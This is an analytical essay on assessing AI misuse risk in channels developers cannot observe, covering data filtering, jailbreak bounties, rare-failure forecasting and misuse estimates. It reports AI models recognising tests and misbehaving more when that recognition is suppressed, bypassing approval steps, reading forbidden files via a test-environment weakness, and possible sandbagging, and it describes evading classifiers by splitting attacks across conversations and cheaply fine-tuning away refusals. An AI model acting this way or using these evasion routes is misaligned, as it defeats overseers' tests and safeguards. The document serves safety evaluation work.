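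The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Many of the questions are easy to guess (always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set), so they removed the guessable ones and ran another version that doesn't show the model the answers side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and the filtering didn't reduce their general abilities.

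O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of threat-related science, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of threat-related science.

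In absolute terms this is still a small obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, because the set they used belongs to a project that cost more than $200,000. But once one group has paid and published the retrained model, everyone else can get it for free. For open weights, filtering therefore supports the claim that restoring the knowledge is expensive, but not the stronger claim that it is impossible.

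Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each one. The filtered models did well. A safeguard added after training made it harder for the models to use the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a model offers limited extra help if the user could have found and read the same paper. That argument is reasonable for single facts but weaker for a capable model that can read a hundred papers, resolve the contradictions between them and turn the result into a plan. The small models in this study could not do that.

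Later work suggests that filtering can be made stronger:

- *Precision.* Removing whole documents also discards useful text, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* studies filtering at the level of tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports from that work that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters.
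- *Active suppression.* Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model, at intervals, to become worse at predicting it. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one as it did after filtering alone. They measured this by how well the model predicted medical papers, which is some way from measuring what it could help someone do.
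- *Specialised models.* The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes resistance to further training as untested for biological models like these.

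All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and light filtering may have no effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved some of the other biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that its biology scores were similar to those of o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved those datasets. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. If so, it should help less with cyber-attacks, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming, which no developer would want to leave out.

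A developer that filters its data should therefore still test the finished model by fine-tuning it to do the harm and giving it the removed documents. If the model passes by a wide margin, the developer can base its inability claim on those tests and use the filtering to help explain why the model passed.

### Models for which the claim can still be made

The developers of the leading hosted models began to give up this claim for biology in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that May that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High. Both decisions were precautionary and did not prove that the models were dangerous, but a developer can't claim inability without ruling the capability out.

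*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by about six months to a year. If that held, the best open-weight models reached a similar level in biology between late 2025 and mid-2026. This is an extrapolation, and a particular model may be weaker in biology than its general ability suggests, but it is enough to put the burden of proof on the developer.

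The change in cyber came later. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues could say that every model they had evaluated was clearly below High. By July 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so neither company could credibly claim that those models lack the skills for a serious attack. If the same lag holds, open-weight models could reach that level within a year of those break-ins.

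| Model | Inability claim in biology | Inability claim in cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Leading hosted models | No, unless new tests rule the capability out | No for the models behind the 2026 break-ins; doubtful for others of similar ability |
| Leading open-weight models released in 2026 | Presume not, until the developer publishes worst-case tests | Unproven without such tests, and likely to be short-lived |
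| gpt-oss-120b | Supported at release, with an unknown margin | Supported at release; needs retesting with newer agent software |
| Small models well behind the frontier | Often possible, after hostile fine-tuning and with documents supplied | Often possible, if the tests allow many attempts |

The last row is the most promising for developers that want to serve private channels, but it will change as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model is safe, and has to repeat the tests for each new generation.

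## Showing before release that safeguards hold when nobody is watching

A developer that can't claim its model is too weak to do serious harm has to claim that its safeguards stop people from misusing the model and that the model won't do serious damage during ordinary work. For a channel it doesn't observe, the developer has to support both claims with tests before release, because it may never hear of a failure afterwards.

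### What each safeguard needs

Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic relies on safeguards to make public access to a very capable model acceptable. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a few trusted partners. When someone asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cyber-attacks, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

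Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains how this works for cyber-attacks. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI classifier, and the two together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic lists three further layers: access controls, safety training and offline monitoring (analysing use after the event). Of these, only offline monitoring depends on stored conversations.

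| Safeguard | What it needs | On a ZDR service | When the user holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The current conversation | Work | Work until someone trains them away |
| Filters that block or reroute requests | The current conversation and control of the servers | Work | The user can leave them out |
| Access for vetted customers only | Proof of identity before use | Works, except against stolen credentials | Ends when someone passes on a copy |
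| Bans based on patterns of use | A history of past requests | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Fixes for new jailbreaks | A report of the jailbreak and control of the model | Work if a tester or outsider reports it | Don't reach existing copies |

10a Labs, one of the companies that tested Fable 5's safeguards, found that the classifiers recognised an attack once enough of its parts had appeared in the same conversation. An attacker can avoid detection by spreading the parts over separate conversations, which only a stored history would connect.

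### The limits of random testing

Three million random trials without a failure support an upper limit of one failure per million requests, by the same arithmetic as for a clean field record. But the limit holds only for requests drawn at random from the same mix as the trials, and attackers don't choose theirs that way. If one wording in ten million gets past a safeguard, three million random trials have a 74% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every request.

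In ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the share missed would be about 1.9%, but they were not independent because they covered only 41 flaws. The model was also not trying to get past the safeguards, so the result is good evidence that the classifiers recognise undisguised work of this kind.

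### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model may behave well in a thousand tests and still fail once it handles millions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such failures from a small test. They estimated each request's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether a reply was harmful. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 will probably look safe in a single trial, but knowing that its p is 0.0001 helps predict failures at scale.

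The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for every request in a test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. This gives the score to expect from the worst of n requests, which converts back into a probability.

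The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line approximately straight.

In practice, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the following invented example, a developer estimates the first two rows from a test set of 1,000 requests and forecasts the others:

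| Number of requests | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

Nothing in the test set looks alarming, but among 100,000 requests the worst would succeed about once in 60 tries.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had an AI write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

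That average covers a wide spread. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must include some very large misses. Most of these probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The share of forecasts that were too low matters more for a safety argument. It was 34%, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer that uses these forecasts should therefore add a margin.

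To keep costs down, most of the misuse experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, not of harmful help in general. In a smaller experiment with full replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5. Jones and colleagues also applied the method to the model's own behavior, using multiple-choice questions about actions like seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Where no test prompt had pushed p above 0.5, the average absolute error was 0.14.

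Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assumed that later requests would come from the same mix. They also assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to the model, so the method suits accidents and the model's own misconduct better than deliberate attacks. Even for accidents, a developer needs a realistic mix of requests. The researchers suggest taking it from past use or a small beta test, but people who choose a private channel may use the model differently from those who tried the beta.

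### Measuring the effort an attack takes

To test safeguards against attackers, developers measure the time, skill and number of attempts needed to defeat the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues used this measure in their example, converting the red team's hours into delays for novices. The measure remains meaningful when attackers adapt, because the testers adapt too.

Anthropic made a claim of this kind before releasing Fable 5. It distinguished jailbreaks that unlock one specific cyber task from universal ones, which unlock most or all such tasks. It expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect. For the tests, it chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

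| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack; no reliable way to complete long tasks |
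| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, about five seeking a universal one | One working attack on Firefox and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |

At launch, Anthropic said that over 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to ITPro. Most of that testing was on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not on Fable 5. Quartz (2026) later reported that, according to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and other organisations had tested the models for "thousands of hours". The two totals may both be right because they cover different groups of testers, but the system card gives details only for the bug-bounty testing.

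The number of hours attackers will spend on the model matters as much as the 1,000 hours of testing. If people found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one would support a 95% upper limit of three per 1,000 hours. If attackers spent 10,000 hours a month on the model (an invented figure), the test result would be compatible with up to 30 universal jailbreaks a month. This is only a rough check of what the test can show, because the real rate isn't constant: people differ in skill and learn from each other.

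Participants in the bounty also worked under restrictions that real attackers can avoid. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind but still completed only 5% of tasks on Fable 5, compared with 73% on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their normal safeguards. This is strong evidence of improvement, but AISI's result is less reassuring because its testers made progress within days and were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

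Anthropic planned to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Without that response, the remaining claim is that the safeguards withstand several days of expert effort. A criminal group could invest that much effort and would have no reason to publish a jailbreak it found. The tests therefore support wide release on a service that Anthropic can update, but not the claim that the safeguards would hold indefinitely in a channel where nobody reports jailbreaks.

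### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the US government had applied export controls barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware, this included Anthropic staff who were not US citizens. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

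The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

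The severity of the jailbreak is disputed. Anthropic says that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. It concludes that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. These comparisons are relevant evidence, but they come from the company whose product was at stake. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On the day of the suspension, the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

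It's also unclear whether the jailbreak was the government's only reason. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that senior officials had clashed with the company's leaders over AI regulation and military uses. It also reports that Amazon first shared its findings with Anthropic and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised broader concerns with US officials. None of this proves the government had another motive.

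The Amazon report doesn't contradict the pre-release claim, which was about universal jailbreaks. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5. The response is more informative. It took 18 days from the order to the lifting of the controls, and it depended on researchers willing to report what they had found and a developer able to withdraw and change the model. The developer of a ZDR service could also have withdrawn and changed the model, but would still have needed the report. If people had downloaded the weights, they could have run the model without the new classifier.

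Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through a wide safety margin before it reaches dangerous behaviour. The margin is in place on release day and would help even if nobody noticed or responded to an attack. This is a sensible choice for a channel with poor visibility, although it means legitimate users have requests blocked.

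Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. Before testing begins, a developer could use such a scale to state which grade would stop a release. For unobserved channels, however, the developer should assume that attackers already have the jailbreak. The draft scale gives a jailbreak no points for availability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but the developer can't know whether someone else has discovered it.

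### Safeguards that have to survive the user

When users hold the weights, a safeguard has to be part of the model and withstand attempts to remove it, a property developers call tamper resistance. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

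Results from 2025 and 2026 are better for models that lack harmful knowledge than for models trained to refuse. The small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted far more retraining than models with safeguards added afterwards, and Glarou and Jaggi's active suppression raised that resistance further. But Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from the much larger gpt-oss-120b. None of these results would justify counting trained refusals as protection against a determined user of a frontier open-weight model.

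The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is a less useful measure for tamper resistance than for a hosted service, because one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone. Suppose removing them costs $200, and a better safeguard raises that to $20,000. If someone publishes the modified model and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $20 per user. A developer should therefore compare the cost of removal with the budget of the best-equipped person who might publish the result.

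Toh and Jain would grant the broadest access only to models whose safety has been demonstrated. For open weights, that includes showing that the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. A hosted service that lets customers fine-tune a model has a smaller version of the same problem, since researchers have removed a closed model's protections this way. But the developer can test each customised version before serving it, without keeping customers' later conversations.

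### When the model recognises the test

Tests of a model's own behaviour are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a system was about to dispense warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called this "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the correct behaviour for the evaluation. It might have acted the same way in a real pharmacy, but the test can't show whether it would.

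Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested, so Anthropic measured test recognition in three other ways. It used probes to compare the model's internal activity with patterns associated with being tested. It looked for signs of suspicion in the output of a tool that translates internal activity into text. It also asked the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to have been a test. All three methods showed high rates of recognition in Anthropic's automated audit, in which another AI puts the model into many situations to see whether it misbehaves.

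The most realistic scenarios came from real coding sessions inside Anthropic. The probes gave these scores similar to those for genuine use, but the other two methods still showed markedly more suspicion. The three measures agreed only weakly, so a single percentage for how often the model recognises a test would be misleading. The model also recognised tests more often as the scenarios became more suspicious. This may limit how realistic tests can be, because the situations that worry developers most are often bizarre.

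To test whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, Anthropic dampened three internal patterns linked to that recognition and reran 200 scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model had mentioned being tested. With one pattern dampened, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. The largest increases were in accepting authorisation it couldn't verify and in bypassing approval steps. It also cooperated more with human misuse, but still rarely helped with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

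Anthropic describes the increases as modest. Dampening patterns unrelated to testing also affected misbehaviour, sometimes by a comparable amount, so recognising tests may not explain the whole increase. However, the method reduced the model's suspicion that it was being tested without eliminating it, so it may understate the effect. The increase in cooperation with misuse matters for safeguards because a model that recognises a test may refuse more often than it would in the field. Refusal rates from obvious tests should therefore count for less than results from separate classifiers.

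A model that recognizes a test could also hide its abilities. Anthropic had an AI grader look for this in 2,440 transcripts of capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the nine it flagged as most suspicious. They found no concerning case in the final model. A version trained not to refuse sometimes considered holding back on dangerous tasks, but this didn't make its work materially worse in the cases Anthropic saw.

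### What a behavioural claim can still support

Anthropic remained fairly confident that it could detect major problems in Mythos 5's behaviour. It had realistic data for its own internal use of the model, and suppressing the model's recognition of tests had only a limited effect on its behaviour. Earlier models had also behaved in the field much as tests predicted. More speculatively, the company suggested that the model might also mistake a real high-stakes situation for a test, in which case the test would be representative.

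These reasons are weaker for unobserved channels. Internal coding sessions are a good model of work at Anthropic, but not of work at a bank or a ministry. The company acknowledges that its limited view of government use makes it harder to build realistic tests, particularly for hidden behaviour planted by an outsider through the training data. Poor visibility therefore also weakens the evidence available before release. The good record of earlier models comes from use that someone could observe, and it may not hold for a different model in a private setting.

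A low rate of unwanted actions doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a successor from September 2026, took one type of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, each time trying to finish the user's task. Over 100 million completions, that rate would allow nearly 10,000 such actions, and nobody would count them in an unobserved channel. In outside testing, the model also exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to access. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

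A developer can still defend a limited claim about the model's behaviour. It can state how often the model seriously misbehaved in tests built from realistic work, forecast how that might grow with more use, and show that the result stays below the threshold when the developer suppresses the model's recognition of tests. The claim should name the kinds of work and the tools the tests covered. For other work, and for rare high-stakes situations that no test reproduces convincingly, the developer should assume the model may misbehave and show that the damage would be tolerable given the model's access.

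## Setting assumptions for use that nobody observes

Tests before release show what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but not how many people will misuse it where the developer can't see them. To judge whether an unobserved channel is acceptable, the developer has to quantify that misuse, and some of the figures will have to be assumptions.

### Five quantities for each channel

The expected harm per year from one channel is

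V × h × q × (1 − c) × D

Here V is the number of uses per year and h is the share that are serious attempts at the harm, so V × h is the number of attempts per year. Each attempt has probability q of getting past the channel's safeguards and succeeding. Detection and response stop a share c of those successes in time (c is the d × s of the partial-credit calculation), and D is the average harm from a success. This calculation matches the safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues prefer for frontier AI, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The developer adds up the expected harm across channels and subtracts the harm it would expect without the model.

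| Quantity | Logged API | ZDR service | Customer-run copies | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (V) | Measured | Measured | Licence terms and customers' reports | Downloads, scans and leaks give a lower limit |
| Harmful share (h) | Estimated from logs | Mostly assumed; filters count only what they block | Assumed | Assumed |
| Chance of success (q) | Red-team tests | Red-team tests | Tests on modified copies | Tests on the most dangerous version anyone could make |
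| Share stopped (c) | Planted misuse and drills | Near zero without evidence | Zero, unless the customer monitors and reports | Zero |
| Harm per success (D) | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

Even the logged API gives less certainty than the table suggests. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure includes only the people Anthropic caught and counts accounts rather than attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many operations in detail, but the company chose them because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate an average.

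A success rate also depends on what the developer counts as an attempt. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who scanned 9,180 machines with an AI-built tool and stole data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. A hacktivist in Anthropic's report got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, or 33%. These rates count each machine or target as an attempt. If an attempt is a whole campaign, both rates are 100%. Any of these definitions works, as long as the developer uses the same one for V × h and for q.

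D is an assumption in every column because developers rarely see what happens after a success. Anthropic can often watch an influence operation being built, but it can't follow the operation once it goes live and depends on outside research to learn how many people it reached. Using the same D for every channel simplifies comparisons, but that value may be too low for private channels if people with bigger plans try harder to hide.

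### Counting without logs

Some evidence about unobserved channels comes from leaks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) mentions a breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, that exposed about 19,000 users. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on the leaked source code of a similar service with more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. The service ran an open model from Mistral, instructed to pose as an unrestricted AI. It mostly retold public security articles, and some of the advertised hacking features didn't exist. This leak therefore provides evidence about both the number of users and their chance of success.

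Internet scans can provide a lower limit on volume. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day search for internet-exposed machines running Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own hardware. The search found 175,000 machines in 130 countries, and about 23,000 of them produced most of the activity. It missed every machine that wasn't exposed. It also couldn't show what the owners were doing, and most of them probably had lawful purposes, so it provides almost no information about h.

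A developer shouldn't assume that cost keeps the number of attempts low. CNews' *Теневой ИИ* (2026), which reports research by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, lists uncensored models at $6 to $990 a month and some for free. Help Net Security describes a reseller that charged about 5 cents per million input tokens for the open-weight model GLM, when the official price was $1.12.

### Why rates from observed channels don't carry over

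Users choose their channel partly based on the chance of getting caught. Rapid7, a security company, reports that underground AI services advertise privacy or reduced logging alongside uncensored output. The share of harmful attempts measured on the logged API therefore can't reasonably be applied everywhere, although that is the easiest way to fill the gaps, because doing so assumes that users are spread across channels at random.

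Misuse rates estimated from a logged API may be too high or too low for a ZDR service. A hospital may choose a ZDR service to protect its patients, and its staff may misuse the model less than the general public does. But even if only 2% of a channel's users are there to avoid notice, they may account for nearly all of its harmful attempts. Developers can't learn this from the API's logs because those users don't appear in them.

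Displacement, the movement of misuse from observed to unobserved channels, makes the API's figures even less reliable. If better monitoring reduces attempts on the API, attackers may have given up or gone elsewhere, and the logs look the same in both cases.

### Evidence of displacement

Researchers have seen a few attackers switch from models with safeguards to uncensored ones. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), a study of chat logs that attackers left exposed, describes one attacker who did this, and the uncensored model completed the task.

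Attackers also switch accounts within channels that a developer observes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that give AI companies access to Claude so the companies can copy its abilities. When Anthropic bans one of the resellers' accounts, another replaces it, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the hackers in Anthropic's threat report moved their work onto API keys stolen from its customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own. One group used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and the hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

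Posts on criminal forums suggest a wider shift toward open-weight models. Help Net Security reports that mentions of these models rose sharply on 16 forums between February and August 2026. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* also finds a growing preference for uncensored open-weight models, because they are predictable, run privately and don't depend on a provider keeping an account open. The companies behind these findings sell protection against such threats, so they have a commercial interest in reporting a trend.

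Other evidence suggests that most misuse hasn't moved away from mainstream models. In BI.ZONE's analysis of more than 7,400 forum posts, 77% were about bypassing the restrictions of mainstream models and 22% were about uncensored models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), an academic study of cybercrime forums, finds that discussion of "Dark AI" services has fallen since early 2024 and has largely been replaced by discussion of jailbreaking mainstream models. An analyst quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) says hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require considerable expertise and computing power.

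But these sources would miss much of the displacement if it had happened. Forum posts show what people talk about, and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* points out that attackers who run models on their own machines no longer need to buy access or ask questions on public forums. The logs Cisco Talos studied showed mostly closed models, but they came from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Codex, whose users mostly work with closed models.

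Displacement clearly happens, but nobody has measured how much. It is likely to grow as open models become more capable and easier to run. A developer should test a wide range of displacement rates, from a few per cent of attempts to nearly all of them.

Driving attackers to other models doesn't always increase harm. ReliaQuest argues that safeguards are still useful if they push attackers onto weaker models, and BI.ZONE found that none of the popular uncensored models it tested could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. The danger is greatest when attackers can switch without losing capability. A developer makes this possible by selling the same model both through a logged API and as a copy that customers run themselves.

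### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer offers one model through three channels and estimates the yearly attempts at one kind of serious harm:

| Channel | Attempts | Chance of success | Stopped by detection | Successes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged API | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| ZDR service | 200 | 1% | 0% | 2 |
| Customer-run copies | 50 | 20% | 0% | 10 |
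| Total | 1,250 | | | 13 |

Customer-run copies account for 4% of the attempts but 77% of the successes. These attempts have a high chance of success (20%) because users can remove the safeguards and try as often as they like.

Now suppose the API's 1,000 attempts all move to customer-run copies. These copies then have 1,050 attempts and 210 successes, and total successes rise from 13 to 212, even though nobody has become more malicious and the model is the same. The API's own records would show no successes.

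The developer can compare possible changes with and without this displacement:

| Change | Successes without displacement | Successes if the API's attempts move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 212 |
| Detection on the API stops everything | 12 | 212 |
| The ZDR service gets the API's logging and detection | 11.2 | 210.2 |
| The chance of success on customer-run copies falls by half | 8 | 107 |
| Customer-run copies get a weaker model, with a 1% chance of success even when modified | 3.5 | 12.5 |
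| The developer offers no customer-run copies, and those attempts go to the API | 3.05 | 3.05 |

Withdrawing the customer-run copies lowers the total most. If the attempts went to the ZDR service instead of the API, the totals in the last row would be 3.5 and 12.5, the same as with the weaker model. All this assumes that attackers can't get an equally capable model from someone else.

The changes to the API matter least, although the API is where the developer has the most data and control. Detection there prevents nine successful attempts a year, but each attempt that moves to a customer-run copy adds about 0.2 successes on average, so bans do net harm if they drive more than 45 of the 1,000 attempts there. The developer should respond by closing off that route, because bans don't cause this harm when attackers have no better option.

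The figure of 210 is too high if the newcomers are less capable than the 50 people already using customer-run copies. Cisco Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. If the newcomers succeeded only 5% of the time, customer-run copies would produce 60 successes. That is still six times the original number, so the ranking of the changes would stay the same.

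### Assumptions for open weights

A developer who releases open weights should assume that users have removed the safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this themselves. But they can download a version that someone else has modified.

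The developer should also assume that the most skilled user's version will spread. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that others repackage each original an average of 2.4 times, producing about 8,300 further versions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found skilled members of underground forums sharing instructions for self-hosted set-ups with people seeking an alternative to paid criminal services. Running the largest models takes substantial computing power, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, but cheap resellers make this less of an obstacle.

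A modified model spreads to users who may not have the skill of the person who modified it. To estimate q, the developer should therefore combine the most dangerous version of the model from its worst-case tests with a realistic mix of users.

Finally, open-weight models have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, so the estimate has to cover the model's whole life. Suppose a model leads to ten successes in its first year. If the number halves every year because people move on to better models, the five-year total is about 19. If it doubles every year because tools improve and more people learn to use them, the total is 310. An estimate covering only the first year would be ten in both cases.

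An open release can also change the other rows of the calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If this doubled attackers' chance of success on the API and the ZDR service in the worked example, the combined total for those two rows would rise from three to six.

### When caution misleads

A conservative assumption protects against an error in one quantity, but making every assumption as severe as possible can produce a number that has little to do with the real risk.

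Suppose V, h, q and D each have a 5% chance of being more than ten times their best estimates. Setting all four to ten times their best estimates makes the estimated harm 10,000 times larger. But if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the harm has a 5% chance of exceeding 100 times its best estimate, so setting all four that high overstates the cautious figure by a factor of 100. The spread on that scale grows with the square root of the number of quantities, so four of them double it instead of quadrupling it.

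The factor is smaller when the errors are correlated. Attackers prefer channels where they are likely to succeed, so a high q tends to bring more attempts. Setting both q and the number of attempts high is therefore reasonable, but there is less reason to also give D an extreme value.

An assumption can also be cautious about one harm and careless about another:

- *Blocking defenders.* Assuming that most requests about hacking are hostile leads to strict filters, which also stop people who are trying to defend themselves. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked its work.
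- *Assuming that everyone moves.* This is the cautious choice for customer-run copies, but it leaves no attempts on the API. A developer that used the same assumption to plan the API's safeguards would conclude that it didn't need any.
- *Overestimating what attackers can do without the model.* This sounds pessimistic, but the developer subtracts that harm from the total, so a high estimate makes the model look safer.
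- *Keeping a model closed.* *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some closed models could significantly hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. A calculation that covers only misuse leaves these harms out.

The developer should therefore state which harm each assumption is cautious about, and use a different value where a decision concerns another harm.

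Assumptions can also be so severe that no model could pass. The calculation then can't help anyone choose between models or channels, and people will start to ignore it. One way to check for this is to apply the same assumptions to a case where the answer is known. For example, assuming that each of the 4,000 registered users of the service in Kommersant's report made one serious attempt a year, with a 20% chance of success, predicts 800 successes a year from a service that mostly retold public articles. A developer whose assumptions give a result like this should revise them before using them on a new model.

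### Ranges, break-even points and reasons

The developer can give a range for each quantity, instead of one severe value, and see how much each range changes the total. The ranges below are also invented, and each row changes only one quantity in the worked example.

| Quantity | Range | Total successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Share stopped by detection on the API | 99% to 50% | 12.1 to 17 |
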